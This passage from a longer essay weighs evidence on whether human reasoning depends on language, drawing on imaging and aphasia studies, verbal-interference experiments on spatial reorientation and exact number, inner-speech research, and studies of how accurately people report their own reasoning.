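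Even if the words only store a number, there is a good case for counting them as part of the calculation. While she works out 47 × 6, the repeated sound may be the only thing in her mind that preserves the 1,410, and she will use it as that number when she adds. Losing the sound would leave her able to calculate but missing one of the numbers, whereas losing oxygen would stop the whole calculation. The case is weaker for the question about the party, because she may have had a wordless version of it in mind at the same time. A colleague who asked her "What will it be like?" might have brought back the same memories, and few people would call the colleague's question part of her thinking.

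## Whether reasoning survives the loss of language

If people reason in English, the parts of the brain that process English should be active while they reason, and people who lose their English should reason badly. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, found little support for either prediction when they scanned healthy adults solving logic problems and gave similar problems to two men with severe aphasia, the loss of language ability through brain damage.

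### Finding the language network

The language network is a group of brain areas, mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond to word meaning and grammar in speech, writing and sign. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) distinguishes this network from two better-known areas nearby. In its account, Broca's area plans speech movements, Wernicke's area recognizes speech sounds, and neither responds to meaning.

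The language network's exact location varies between people, so Kean and colleagues located it separately in each of their 29 volunteers. Each volunteer read sentences and lists of made-up words in the scanner, and the areas that responded more to the sentences counted as that person's language network. The volunteers then did up to three kinds of logic problem, each with an easier version for comparison.

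In the inductive task, 17 volunteers saw one list of numbers turn into another, for example [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7], and tried to work out the rule. After eight problems with the same rule, the researchers revealed it, and the volunteers applied it to two more lists. They read numbers and typed answers in both parts, but had to search for a rule only in the first.

In the syllogism task, 23 volunteers judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. In an easy problem, the premises might be that if a block is large then it isn't yellow, and that the block is large, with the conclusion that it isn't yellow (modus ponens). A hard problem might start from the same rule, add that the block is yellow, and conclude that it isn't large (modus tollens). In half the problems, made-up words such as "tep" replaced the real ones.

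In the matrix task, 17 volunteers picked the odd one out of four geometric patterns. The hard sets required working out a rule, while in the easy sets the answer was obvious.

The scanner measures a signal that depends on blood oxygen, and the numbers below are percentage changes in that signal, averaged over the language network.

| Task | Response to the easier condition | Change in the harder condition |
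|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.74 (made-up words) | +1.55 (sentences) |
| Number rules | 0.14 (applying a known rule) | +0.26 (finding the rule) |
| Syllogisms | 1.94 (modus ponens) | −0.04 (modus tollens) |
| Patterns | −0.22 (easy sets) | +0.15 (hard sets) |

Finding a number rule increased the network's response about a sixth as much as sentences did. This increase was statistically reliable, but the total response was still lower than for a list of meaningless words. The changes for syllogisms and patterns were small enough to be due to chance.

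Finding number rules and solving hard patterns strongly activated the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that respond to many kinds of difficult task. Hard syllogisms activated some frontal and parietal areas outside that network, but not the network itself.

### What the syllogisms leave open

Hard and easy syllogisms both produced nearly as large a response in the language network as ordinary sentences. Kean and colleagues attribute this to reading, since people have to understand a premise before they can reason from it. Comparing hard syllogisms with easy ones controls for reading and isolates the extra deduction. The volunteers were slower and less accurate on the hard syllogisms, but their language networks responded no more strongly to them.

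This is evidence against the idea that people solve hard syllogisms by silently adding sentences, such as "Suppose it were large. Then it wouldn't be yellow." Those sentences should have increased the language network's response. But easy syllogisms also require a deduction. If the language network carried out that simple step, it probably did so for both hard and easy syllogisms, and comparing the two would have cancelled out that activity along with the activity from reading.

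The made-up words add to the uncertainty. The language network usually responds less to a sentence full of nonsense words than to a real one, but here it responded equally to both. Kean and colleagues guess that the volunteers treated all the words like the letters in algebra, extracted the bare structure of each premise and passed it to a reasoning system elsewhere in the brain. Someone who thinks people reason in Logical Form, the level of grammar without sound, could accept most of this and say the bare structure is Logical Form.

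The number and pattern tasks are better evidence because the network responded weakly in both conditions, so little activity could have been missed by comparing them.

In an earlier imaging study, from 2009, Martin Monti and two colleagues compared judging whether a conclusion followed logically with judging whether two sentences agreed about who did what to whom. Some brain areas responded more to the logic task, and others, close to the traditional language areas, responded more to the language task. Kean and colleagues object that this kind of language task also engages areas that respond to mental effort in general, so the difference is hard to interpret. They do cite a later magnetic brain stimulation experiment, *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* (Coetzee and colleagues, 2023), as agreeing with Monti's result.

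### Two men with severe aphasia

Imaging can show that healthy people don't use the language network for a task, but testing whether the task is possible without language requires people who have lost it. Kean and colleagues tested S.A., aged 78, and G.S., aged 50, who both had extensive damage to the left frontal and temporal lobes. Neither could reliably tell from the sentence "The diver splashed the dolphin" who splashed whom.

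The patients did the number task on paper. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from 40 healthy people of similar age. The healthy people each did ten rules in one sitting, while the patients did about four to six per session, and the shorter sessions may have helped them a little. According to MIT, the patients could also use gestures or a sketch to convey the rules they had found.

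In a standard matrix test, S.A. and G.S. chose the missing piece of a pattern from five options. S.A. solved 25 of 30 problems and G.S. solved 26, scores 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages. Neither man could do the syllogisms, which are made of sentences. Matrix problems require some deduction to rule out wrong answers, but they also require guessing the rule, so the patients' results are weaker evidence about deduction than about induction.

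### Causes, beliefs and sums

Rosemary Varley, a researcher on the 2026 study, had been finding similar cases for decades. In 2000 she and Michael Siegal described a man with almost no grammar who passed tests of causal reasoning and of understanding other people's beliefs. When he saw that a familiar container held something unexpected, he understood that a newcomer would expect the usual contents. In *Science without grammar* (2009), Varley asked whether people with severe aphasia can form and test hypotheses, as scientists do. Fedorenko and colleagues list scientific reasoning among the abilities that can survive aphasia.

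Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2006), in *Intact 1st and 2nd order false belief reasoning*, report a third patient, P.H., who did almost perfectly on tests of mistaken beliefs, including a wordless test of what one person thinks another person believes. P.H. had trouble with clauses such as "that the box is empty" in "she thinks that the box is empty". Some psychologists think that children need to master these clauses before they can reason about mistaken beliefs. Even if they do, P.H.'s results suggest that adults can keep reasoning about mistaken beliefs after losing that mastery.

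*Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), by Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, reports the cases most relevant to multiplying 47 by 36. One of the three men tested, S.A., did no better than chance at telling "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man". But the men could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59, which also differ only in order, and they could add, subtract, multiply, divide and work out sums with brackets.

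One of them, a former professor called S.O., could write the correct number word for only 14% of small quantities, though he always wrote the correct digit. This is strong evidence against the view that exact arithmetic must be done in number words. Munroe's claim is weaker, since digits would also count as a number code. The men could write down intermediate results on paper, so they had a substitute for repeating "fourteen hundred and ten".

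### How far the evidence extends

Fedorenko and colleagues argue from cases like these, and from many other scans, that no form of thinking tested so far requires language. They say the language network shows little activity while people do mathematics, read computer code or consider what someone else is thinking.

Activity in language areas during a task doesn't prove that the thinking depends on them. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the language network responds when people understand events without words, but that they can do this without the network. The same caution applies to *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* (Hino, Umejima and colleagues, 2025), which argues that linguistic factors are critical to conscious thinking. The study looked for brain activity common to picture quizzes and sign-language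 stories in native signers. Such activity could mean that the signers reasoned in language, or that they put the pictures into signs without needing to.

Fedorenko and colleagues also point to people whose language is good but whose reasoning is impaired, such as some people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome. These cases show that language isn't enough for reasoning. But reasoning in sentences also requires memory and attention, so people who believe we reason in words should expect such cases too.

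Their last argument is that languages look designed for communication. Common words tend to be short, and ambiguity lets speakers leave out what listeners already know. Ambiguity would be strange in a medium of thought, they say, because our thoughts don't seem ambiguous. This resembles Fodor's argument from explicitness and has the same gap, which is that a system shaped mainly by communication could also be useful for reasoning. The word "primarily" in their title allows for this.

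### Patients who lose both

Many people with aphasia reason badly. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) examined records of people who had had strokes in the left side of the brain. Among 60 of these people, those with aphasia scored about 35% on a test of arranging pictures into a story, compared with 61% for those without. The two groups did about equally well at matching faces, which takes little reasoning.

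In a related test, 81 patients sorted cards by a rule that the examiner kept changing without telling them. Those with aphasia worked out an average of 2.6 of the six rules, while the others worked out 4.4. The worse patients understood speech, the fewer rules they found, and nobody with the most severe comprehension problems found more than one.

Kean and colleagues reply that language areas lie close to areas for other kinds of thinking, so a stroke can easily damage both. One person who reasons well without language is therefore more informative than many who have lost both abilities. This is a good reply because Baldo and colleagues took the size of the damage into account, but this doesn't account for its location, and they admit that separate, overlapping networks could explain their results. One of their patients with severe comprehension problems also scored 70% on the picture stories.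 They call this moderately impaired, but it is above the average for the patients without aphasia.

In *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia*, a 2025 study, 14 people who were gradually losing their grammar to a brain disease did worse than healthy people at judging wordless videos about mistaken beliefs. Their ability to repeat sentences of varying complexity best predicted how well they did, but the disease may have damaged several abilities at once, so this does not show that losing grammar caused their poorer performance.

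Baldo and colleagues raise the more serious objection that the famous patients had lost grammar but kept many words, and perhaps some inner speech. S.A. fits this description. In 2005 he matched 60 of 66 spoken words to the right pictures, when guessing would have given him about 16. A man who can't understand a sentence might still be able to say "reverse" to himself. Baldo and colleagues accept that reasoning doesn't depend on grammar, and claim only that the rest of language helps. They add that P.H., who reasoned so well about mistaken beliefs, did badly on the card-sorting test.

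We can't answer this from the patients alone, but the scans help. The language network responds to word meanings as well as to grammar, and it barely responded while healthy people were finding number rules. If they had been relying on meaningful words, it should have responded more. In an interview for *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language* (Dolan, 2026), Kean says that either method alone leaves room for other explanations. The combined evidence is weaker for card sorting and picture stories, because Kean and colleagues didn't test those in the scanner.

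Even a few patients can test the claim that nobody can find such rules without understanding sentences, because one clear exception refutes it. Kean and colleagues explain that they needed people with very severe aphasia, who are rare, because anyone with milder damage might be reasoning with what remains of the language network. But two patients can't show how common their abilities are. The 2005 and 2026 studies also overlap, because S.A. appears in both.

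### What adults may owe to language

S.A. and G.S. had used language for decades before they lost it, so they may have needed it to learn how to reason. Kean and colleagues say they didn't test this.

Baldo and colleagues describe a deaf woman, whom they call Chelsea, who had no exposure to language until she was 32. She then learned many words but very little grammar. On one pattern test, she solved every item that required only completing a visual design, but just 20% of those that required relating several features. She was good at jigsaws and at copying designs with blocks. But she had also missed school and other things that people learn through language, so we can't tell how much of her difficulty came from the lack of language itself.

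Fedorenko and colleagues answer that other deaf people who grew up without language have learned mathematics and can reason about causes and relations, although some of these abilities develop late. They also report that language and reasoning already use separate brain networks in young children. Neither point rules out a large role for language in learning. In *How important is language for human like intelligence*, Lupyan and colleagues (2026) argue that children who learn a language also learn abstractions that a culture has built up over time. But as Kean and colleagues point out, people also learn many concepts by looking at things, and nobody concludes that they must use vision whenever they think with those concepts.

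### Words the scanner could miss

Kean and colleagues accept that people might use language too briefly for this kind of scan to detect, and they suggest recording from electrodes inside the brain. Such brief use couldn't be essential to tasks that the patients can do, but it might still be part of how healthy people do them.

Scans of the language network could also miss inner speech that relies on other brain areas. Many verbal interference experiments keep people's speech busy by having them repeat syllables or words during another task. Kean and colleagues criticize these experiments because the repetition mostly engages the areas for pronouncing and hearing speech, which lie outside the language network. If silently repeating "fourteen hundred and ten" works the same way, a person could depend on those words while her language network stayed quiet. The scans are therefore much better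 evidence about thinking with meaning and grammar than about holding the sound of a number in memory.

### Watumull's reply

The linguist Watumull (2024) rejects the whole approach in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*. He thinks language creates thoughts, and that putting a thought into words is part of forming it. He also complains that Fedorenko and colleagues don't define "language" or "thought".

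Watumull's main argument relies on Chomsky's distinction between competence, the knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge. Some people can't read but have normal language, so a failure to read doesn't show that knowledge of language is missing. Watumull says that tests of aphasia likewise measure only whether people can use their language, so S.A.'s knowledge of language might be intact and still be structuring his thoughts.

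When someone can no longer read but can still talk, though, their speech is independent evidence that their knowledge of language survives. S.A. did no better than chance on tests of grammar, whether he was listening or reading, and could write only a few phrases. The main reason to think his grammar is intact would be that he can reason, and that assumes what Watumull is trying to prove.

Watumull makes a better point about inner speech. Fedorenko and colleagues had argued that inner speech can't be necessary for thinking, since some people report no inner voice. He replies that language might structure thought without anyone hearing it. But he means an abstract system for building structures, which can be filled with words, musical notes or numbers, rather than English or any other natural language. He calls this system "effectively a 'language of thought'". If S.A. uses such a system to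 find number rules, he still does so without English. Watumull's view of what people think in is closer to Fodor's than his title suggests.

### Which positions survive

S.A. can still reason although he can't use words in sentences, which is strong evidence against the claim that all conceptual thinking is inner speech. Gauker could say that the silent words in S.A.'s brain have survived, but he would then need evidence for them other than the reasoning itself. Kompa has a similar problem, since she would have to say that S.A.'s speech production system was still structuring his thoughts.

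This evidence counts less against Carruthers's 1998 view of conscious thinking, because he allows that some of it is done in pictures, and a person might find some number rules by picturing the lists. The patients who understood mistaken beliefs are harder for him to explain, though he could say that they did so unconsciously.

He had himself proposed a more direct test of his theory that sentences combine the outputs of separate modules. Baldo and colleagues report that Varley and others gave five people with aphasia a task that required combining the layout of a space with a landmark, much like the one in the room with the blue wall. The researchers concluded that language wasn't critical to the task but probably helped. Each new patient makes it harder to believe that Logical Form survives severe aphasia, unless someone can detect it independently of the reasoning it is supposed to explain.

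The evidence from aphasia best supports the communicative conception, on which language only communicates thoughts. Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, goes further and says that research on severe aphasia supports Fodor's Mentalese, an inner language of symbols. The research does support some medium of thought other than English, but Kean and colleagues list several other candidates, such as picture-like models of a situation or templates drawn from past experience.

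The results are also compatible with the view that words are tools within longer reasoning. Kean and colleagues accept that people can use words to offload "partial or intermediate products of internal computation", though they say that digits and diagrams do this too, and they don't think this amounts to thinking in words. But someone who counts the stored 1,410 as part of the multiplication can accept all their results, because even if G.S. could solve every puzzle without words, the person doing the multiplication might still be using them.

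## Whether thinking suffers when words are missing or blocked

Besides studying patients with aphasia, researchers can test healthy people who never learned certain words, or they can use verbal interference, such as having people repeat a recording aloud while doing another task. Much of the research tests how well people find a hidden object after losing their bearings or keep track of an exact number of things.

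### Lost in a rectangular room

Carruthers's theory is that sentences combine the outputs of separate mental modules, and he tests it against an experiment in a room with one blue wall. An earlier version of the experiment used rats. Cheng and Newcombe, in *Geometry, features, and orientation in vertebrate animals*, describe how Cheng let a rat eat three of seven food pellets in one place in a rectangular box, then removed the rat. Ninety seconds later he put it in an identical box with the remaining pellets under sawdust in the same place. The rat often dug there, but also often at the diagonally opposite place.

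A rectangle looks the same after half a turn, so if one corner has a long wall on its left and a short wall on its right, the corner diagonally opposite does too. The box's corners also had different textures, and two of them had smells, which the rats could have used to tell the two places apart. But none of the three rats chose the right place reliably more often than the opposite one.

Hermer and Spelke (1996), in *Modularity and development*, ran a similar test with 16 children aged 18 to 24 months, in a room about four feet by six. A parent hid a toy in a corner, covered the child's eyes, turned the child around at least four times and then let the child search. When one short wall was blue, the children had enough information to find the right corner every time. In their first three tries, they chose it 15 times out of 48 and the opposite corner 25 times. Sixteen university students,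 who turned themselves around with their eyes closed, chose the right corner 46 times out of 48.

Hermer and Spelke later asked 12 of the students how they had decided where to look. All 12 mentioned the blue wall. When the room had been entirely white, the students had nearly always chosen one of the two corners that fit its shape, but only two mentioned the shape, and many thought they had guessed at random. Adults seem able to say easily that they used a wall's color, but not that they used the room's shape.

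Children start to succeed at about six, when many of them also start to use "left" and "right" without prompting. *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition* (Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson, 1999) reports that among five- to seven-year-olds, producing phrases with these words predicted success, while age, nonverbal IQ, vocabulary and understanding of spatial words did not. It is odd that understanding did not predict success, because a child who understands "left of the blue wall" has already combined a direction with a color.

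To test whether adults rely on words during the search, Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues had 16 students repeat newspaper articles aloud as they heard them. The students chose the correct corner and the opposite one about equally often, as the toddlers had. Without the articles, they usually chose the correct one. The results were much the same for another 16 students in a larger room. A further 16 clapped along to a complicated, changing rhythm instead. They did worse than when they only had to search, but clearly better than the students repeating speech.

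Repeating speech might have stopped people from noticing the blue wall. To check this, the researchers hid a sticker directly behind one of two short walls, one blue and one white, and carried both walls out of the room. Of 12 people who were repeating speech, 11 chose the wall of the right color. In a harder version, the toy was in a corner to the left or right of one wall, so people had to remember both the color and the side. Twelve people with no second task mostly succeeded. Sixteen who were repeating speech tended to remember the side but chose the wrong color as often as the right one.

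People who were repeating speech could use color or shape alone, but they failed when they needed both. This looks like good evidence for Carruthers.

### Fish, toddlers and bigger rooms

Chickens, pigeons, fish and monkeys have also used both, in experiments listed in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms* (Ratliff and Newcombe, 2005). Some of these animals had a lot of training, and even Cheng's rats learned to favor the correct corner when the food was always there. But toddlers also succeed, with only a few tries, if the room is big enough. Cheng and Newcombe report that Learmonth and two colleagues tested four-year-olds in a room with movable walls. In the small room, the children chose the correct corner 35% of the time and the opposite one 41%. In the larger room, the figures were 57% and 23%.

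A four-year-old knows the same words in both rooms, so language can't explain the difference. *Getting Our Bearings* lists several competing theories, including one that children can use landmarks from an early age but at first give them little weight. A distant wall may be a better guide to direction than a near one, so children could give it more weight.

Carruthers replies that fish and chickens use one clue and then the other, and these children could be doing the same. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues accept that a rule such as "look for blue, then turn left" would work in their experiment, and they suspect that people could learn it with enough practice or time to think.

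The reply protects the theory but weakens the evidence for it. If a fish can find the right corner in two steps, a student may do the same, so the student's success doesn't show that they combined information. A student who fails while repeating speech may just not have thought of the rule. Carruthers would need a task that no sequence of simple steps could solve.

### Clearer instructions

Ratliff and Newcombe suspected that the students had failed partly because they didn't know what they were supposed to do. In 1999 the experimenters had told them only that they would see something happen, should try to notice it and would have to answer questions about it. The successful students in 1996 had known they would have to find a hidden object.

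Ratliff and Newcombe gave 19 students the vague instructions. They told another 19 exactly what the task was and gave them one practice try. Another 16 heard the vague instructions but did a spatial task instead of repeating speech. These students pictured a block letter and went around its corners in their heads, saying, for example, "yes" for each corner at the very top or bottom and "no" for the others. The table gives the average number of correct first choices out of four in the room with the blue wall. Someone who used only the shape of the room would get about two.

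| Second task and instructions | Without the second task | With the second task |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating speech, vague instructions | 3.32 | 2.68 |
| Repeating speech, clear instructions | 3.74 | 3.48 |
| Picturing letters, vague instructions | 3.56 | 2.06 |

When the instructions were clear, repeating speech made no reliable difference. The practice try may have given these students time to work out a plan in words, but they couldn't have used it to predict where the keys would be next. They still had to connect a color with a side while they were talking.

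This is strong evidence that adults can solve the problem with their speech occupied, but it doesn't fully explain the 1999 result. The students who clapped did better than those who repeated speech, even though both groups had the same instructions. Ratliff and Newcombe reply that clapping was the wrong comparison because it makes little demand on spatial thinking. In their own experiment, picturing letters impaired performance more than repeating speech did. But they didn't check whether the two tasks were equally hard, so picturing letters may have had a larger effect just because it was harder.

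Later experiments also found less interference from verbal tasks than the 1999 study had. In *Spatial reorientation*, Hupbach, Hardt and colleagues found that a spatial task disrupted people's searches, while a verbal task had a weak effect at most. In *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation*, repeating meaningful speech interfered only when the instructions were unclear and there were visual distractions. Repeating nonsense syllables had a similar effect to repeating prose. If people needed English sentences to combine color and shape, prose should have interfered more, because repeating it occupies grammar and meaning as well as pronunciation.

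### What a fair test needs

Repeating speech takes attention, memory and effort as well as language. A fair test needs a comparison task that is just as hard but doesn't use language. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues tried to match their tasks for difficulty. They had 15 other students look for a letter L among Ts on a screen while repeating speech, tapping a rhythm or saying "na" in time with it. The students repeating speech were slightly faster and more accurate, which suggests that speech was no harder than rhythm. But each group had only five students, and searching a screen may not reveal how much a task interferes with remembering a place.

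In *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012) used a better method to study number. They adjusted the difficulty of a verbal and a spatial task separately for each participant, which matters because a person who finds spatial puzzles easy may find it exhausting to talk and listen at once.

The order of the tasks matters too. In the 1999 room experiments, the students always searched while repeating speech first and without it afterwards, when they had already had some practice. The researchers noted that order had made no difference in their earlier studies, but the students in those studies had known the task from the start. Experimenters also need to check that people keep up the second task, since someone who falls silent for a few seconds could use that time to say "left of blue". Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues did this well,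 replacing participants who stopped for more than two seconds.

Even in a well-designed experiment, people who do worse while repeating speech may have been relying on words only because words were convenient, and might do as well with another method after practice. People who do just as well may still have been thinking with meaning and grammar, because, as Kean and colleagues warn, repeating speech may occupy only pronunciation.

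### Growing up without "left"

Studying people who lack certain words avoids some of these problems, because nobody has to do two tasks at once. Pyers, Shusterman and colleagues tested two groups of deaf adults in Nicaragua for *Evidence from an emerging sign language reveals that language supports spatial cognition* (2010). Both groups had learned a new sign language at the same age, but about ten years apart, and the older group had learned it when it was still very simple. The older signers had trouble communicating systematically about left and right, according to Wesleyan University's *Shusterman's Study Featured in National Academy of Sciences Publication*.

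The younger signers, then in their twenties, did better than the older ones, then in their thirties, at finding hidden objects in two tasks. One task began by disorienting the signers, and those who marked left and right more consistently in their signing did better on it. Both groups had spent decades finding their way around, so lack of practice is unlikely to explain the older signers' difficulty.

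In National Geographic's *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought*, Pyers concludes that these skills depend crucially on language. But people may need language only to learn them. Someone who signs "to the left of the wall" hundreds of times has to notice each time which side things are on, and might keep noticing even when not signing. That would explain why adults with clear instructions can search successfully while repeating speech, which would be surprising if they needed words to search.

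Hyde et al. (2010) describe a deaf 13-year-old who had grown up with very little language. The child could find things by the shape of a room or by a landmark, but did badly when a task required both. The child had a poor spatial vocabulary, but knew number words and was good at basic arithmetic with exact numbers. One child can't prove much, but the contrast suggests that particular words can matter more than having a complete language.

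### Exact numbers without number words

In a 2001 study, Elizabeth Spelke and Sanna Tsivkin taught Russian-English bilinguals new facts and sums in one of their languages and tested them in both. The volunteers retrieved exact numbers more efficiently in the language they had learned them in, but the language of the test made no such difference for approximate numbers.

The result suggests that people store exact number facts in a particular language, as someone who chanted multiplication tables remembers the words "six sevens are forty-two". It doesn't show that they need that language to understand what 42 is, since a person may remember something in only one language and still understand it in any other language they speak.

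The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) asked Pirahã speakers to describe sets of one to ten spools of thread. When the experimenters added spools one at a time, everyone used the word *hói* for one spool. When the experimenters took spools away from a set of ten, some people used *hói* for as many as six, so it seems to mean something like "few".

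They then showed 14 adults a number of spools and asked them to lay out the same number of balloons. The results depended on how the spools were arranged:

| Arrangement of the spools | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| An even line alongside the balloons | 54 of 56 |
| A line broken into small groups | 50 of 56 |
| A line at right angles to the balloons | 24 of 56 |
| A line hidden after it was complete | 24 of 56 |
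| Dropped one at a time into a cup | 12 of 36 |

Nine of the 14 people did the task with the cup. In the three harder tasks, answers were roughly right, and errors grew in proportion to the number of spools. Babies and many animals estimate quantities in the same way.

Peter Gordon had earlier found errors even with the line alongside, and concluded that people without number words have no concept of exact quantity. Frank and colleagues attribute those errors to Gordon's materials, which were batteries that could roll about on an uneven surface. They conclude that the Pirahã understand exact quantity and lack only a way of keeping track of it.

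Matching balloons to spools may not show that the Pirahã can think about exact numbers, since anyone can put a balloon next to each spool without thinking about how many there are. The Pirahã clearly understand that one balloon too many is a mistake, which is an important part of the idea of exact quantity. But a person can know that two lines of objects match without ever thinking about a particular number, such as seven.

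Pitt et al. (2022) tested the Tsimane', an indigenous people of Bolivia whose adults differ in how far they can count. In a matching task, people gave exact answers only within the range they could count to, and estimated beyond it. Schooling might explain why some people did better overall, but it doesn't easily explain why each person's limit fell within their own counting range. This is good evidence that people get their concepts of particular large numbers from counting words, or at least can't use those concepts without the words.

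The Pirahã might also do badly because exact numbers have little use in their daily lives. That explanation is less plausible for another group in which Pitt et al. mention a similar pattern, deaf Nicaraguan adults who never learned a sign language and communicate with their own gestures. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues tested four of these adults in 2011. The four lived among people who count, had jobs and handled money, but they couldn't reliably match sets of more than three objects or hold up the right number of fingers.

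Brian Butterworth and colleagues, however, found that Australian children aged four to seven who spoke languages with few or little-used number words did about as well on number tasks as English-speaking children. But Frank and colleagues point out that the English-speaking children got fewer than half of problems like 3 + 1 right, and only about a fifth of problems like 5 + 3. They can't have been making much use of their number words, so the comparison is little evidence of what number words can do.

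### Blocking the count

Frank and colleagues also gave the Pirahã tasks to 35 English speakers, mostly from around MIT, who repeated radio news aloud as they worked. With the spools in view, they were nearly always right. They also did fairly well when the line was hidden or at right angles to the balloons, where the Pirahã had struggled. With the cup, they made the same kind of errors as the Pirahã, though fewer, and their answers showed the same reliance on estimation.

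Someone who has seen a whole line of spools can remember its length or picture it in groups. Spools dropped into a cup leave no line to remember, so the English speakers needed to count them, which they couldn't do while talking.

In follow-up experiments, speech impaired performance more while people were taking in the quantity than while they were recalling it. When Frank and colleagues matched the difficulty of the verbal and spatial tasks for each person, the verbal task impaired performance more and changed the pattern of errors, so general distraction can't be the whole explanation. Earlier work on counting supports the same conclusion. People who quickly repeated "the" made many more errors than people who tapped a finger or only listened to speech.

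These findings suggest that number words help people establish a quantity as well as remember it. Talking interfered while people were establishing the number. If they could have worked out that there were nine spools without words, and used the word "nine" only to remember the result, talking should have interfered mainly after the count.

They are also reasonable evidence that the words are part of the thought. An English speaker counting the spools says "nine" as the ninth one drops, while her sense of quantity gives her only "about nine". By Carruthers's test for whether a sentence is part of a thought, the word is dispensable only if something else carries the exact content, and in this experiment nothing else seems to. But a person could keep count on her fingers or on an imagined abacus, and the man with aphasia who wrote correct digits but could rarely write number words evidently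 used another code. To keep an exact count, people need some exact symbol, and for most English speakers counting in their heads it is a word.

### People who rarely talk to themselves

Some people say they have little or no inner speech. In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, by Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan (2024), these people did worse on verbal memory than people with a lot of inner speech, and found it harder to judge whether the names of pictured objects rhymed. They did as well as the other group at switching between adding and subtracting. Familiar categories, such as cats and dogs, also had similar effects on how the two groups judged pictures.

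The result for task switching is surprising because earlier experiments had linked this ability to people silently telling themselves what to do next. People with little inner speech may have learned another way to keep track. If so, verbal interference can make words look more necessary than they are, because it suddenly blocks a method people normally use, while those who never relied on that method have had years to find another.

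The comparison relies on self-reports, and a questionnaire can't distinguish people who lack inner speech from people who don't notice it. The differences in memory and rhyming suggest that the reports reflect something real. But people who hear no inner voice might still use English words without experiencing their sounds, as Gauker would expect.

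## Whether people's accounts of their reasoning are accurate

Psychologists have often caught people giving false explanations of what they did. It is tempting to infer that the sentences in people's heads are also just stories, and that the real work happens elsewhere. But this runs together two uses of words. The woman multiplying 47 by 36 says "fourteen hundred and ten" to herself while she is still working. If a friend later asks how she got the answer, she might say "I did the tens first." "Fourteen hundred and ten" is about a number, and it may help her finish the sum. "I did the tens first" is about her own thinking, and she already has the answer when she says it, so it could be false without affecting the sum at all. (Language models can also explain an answer they have already given.)

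### Stockings and swinging cords

The best-known evidence that people can be wrong about their own reasons comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered when the researchers asked.

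In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Later they had to name a detergent, and the pair made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such questions, memorizing the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students explained their answers by saying, for example, that their mothers used Tide. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all of them could remember most of the pairs.

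These explanations may have been partly right. Going by the 10% figure, about half the students who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway. The word "ocean" may also have had the most effect on students who grew up with Tide at home. Nisbett and Wilson accept that the factors they varied may have been only part of the cause.

They also describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, which is closer to reasoning. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together in several ways. When they had been stuck for some minutes, he casually set one cord moving as he wandered around the room. They typically took less than 45 seconds to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When asked how they got the idea, they said things like "It just dawned on me." Even after persistent questioning, slightly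 fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint. Some people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found didn't help. All of these people said the twirling had helped and the moving cord hadn't.

### Explaining yourself like a stranger

Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their behavior by working out what would plausibly have caused it. Someone might say they preferred a stocking for its weave rather than its place on a table, because the weave is a more plausible reason. If they are right, a stranger should be able to explain that person's behavior just as well.

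Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on a job applicant. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not read the file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgments. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

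| Quality rated | Readers' accounts and the real effects | Readers' accounts and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers correctly identified what had influenced their judgments of intelligence, but so did the outsiders. For the other three qualities, the readers' accounts closely resembled what anyone would have guessed and bore little relation to what had influenced them.

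Critics have attacked both the statistics and the reasoning. A reanalysis of the applicant study concluded that some of the original tests were inappropriate and that the readers did have some access to their own thinking. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that the review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect. They also object to the comparison with outsiders, which does seem weak when the two groups agree and are both right. If you hit your thumb with a hammer, you feel the pain directly, even though a stranger could correctly guess that it hurts.

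The comparison is more convincing when both groups make the same mistakes, as they did about likability. But Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their results therefore show that sincere explanations can be badly mistaken, but they don't measure how often this happens.

### Causes and steps

*Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article on the stockings study, argues that the researchers asked shoppers about the wrong thing. The article distinguishes the causes of a decision from the process of deciding, and holds that only the process is a proper target of introspection. A shopper might know that she compared the pairs and chose the last one without knowing that its position led her to choose it.

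The position might even have affected her choice through her inner speech. Suppose shoppers tend to be readier to commit by the time they reach the last pair, and this made her say to herself "these feel softer" and then choose them. Her explanation that they felt softer would leave out the position, but what she said to herself would still have led to her choice. This is only a possibility, because nobody recorded what the shoppers were saying to themselves.

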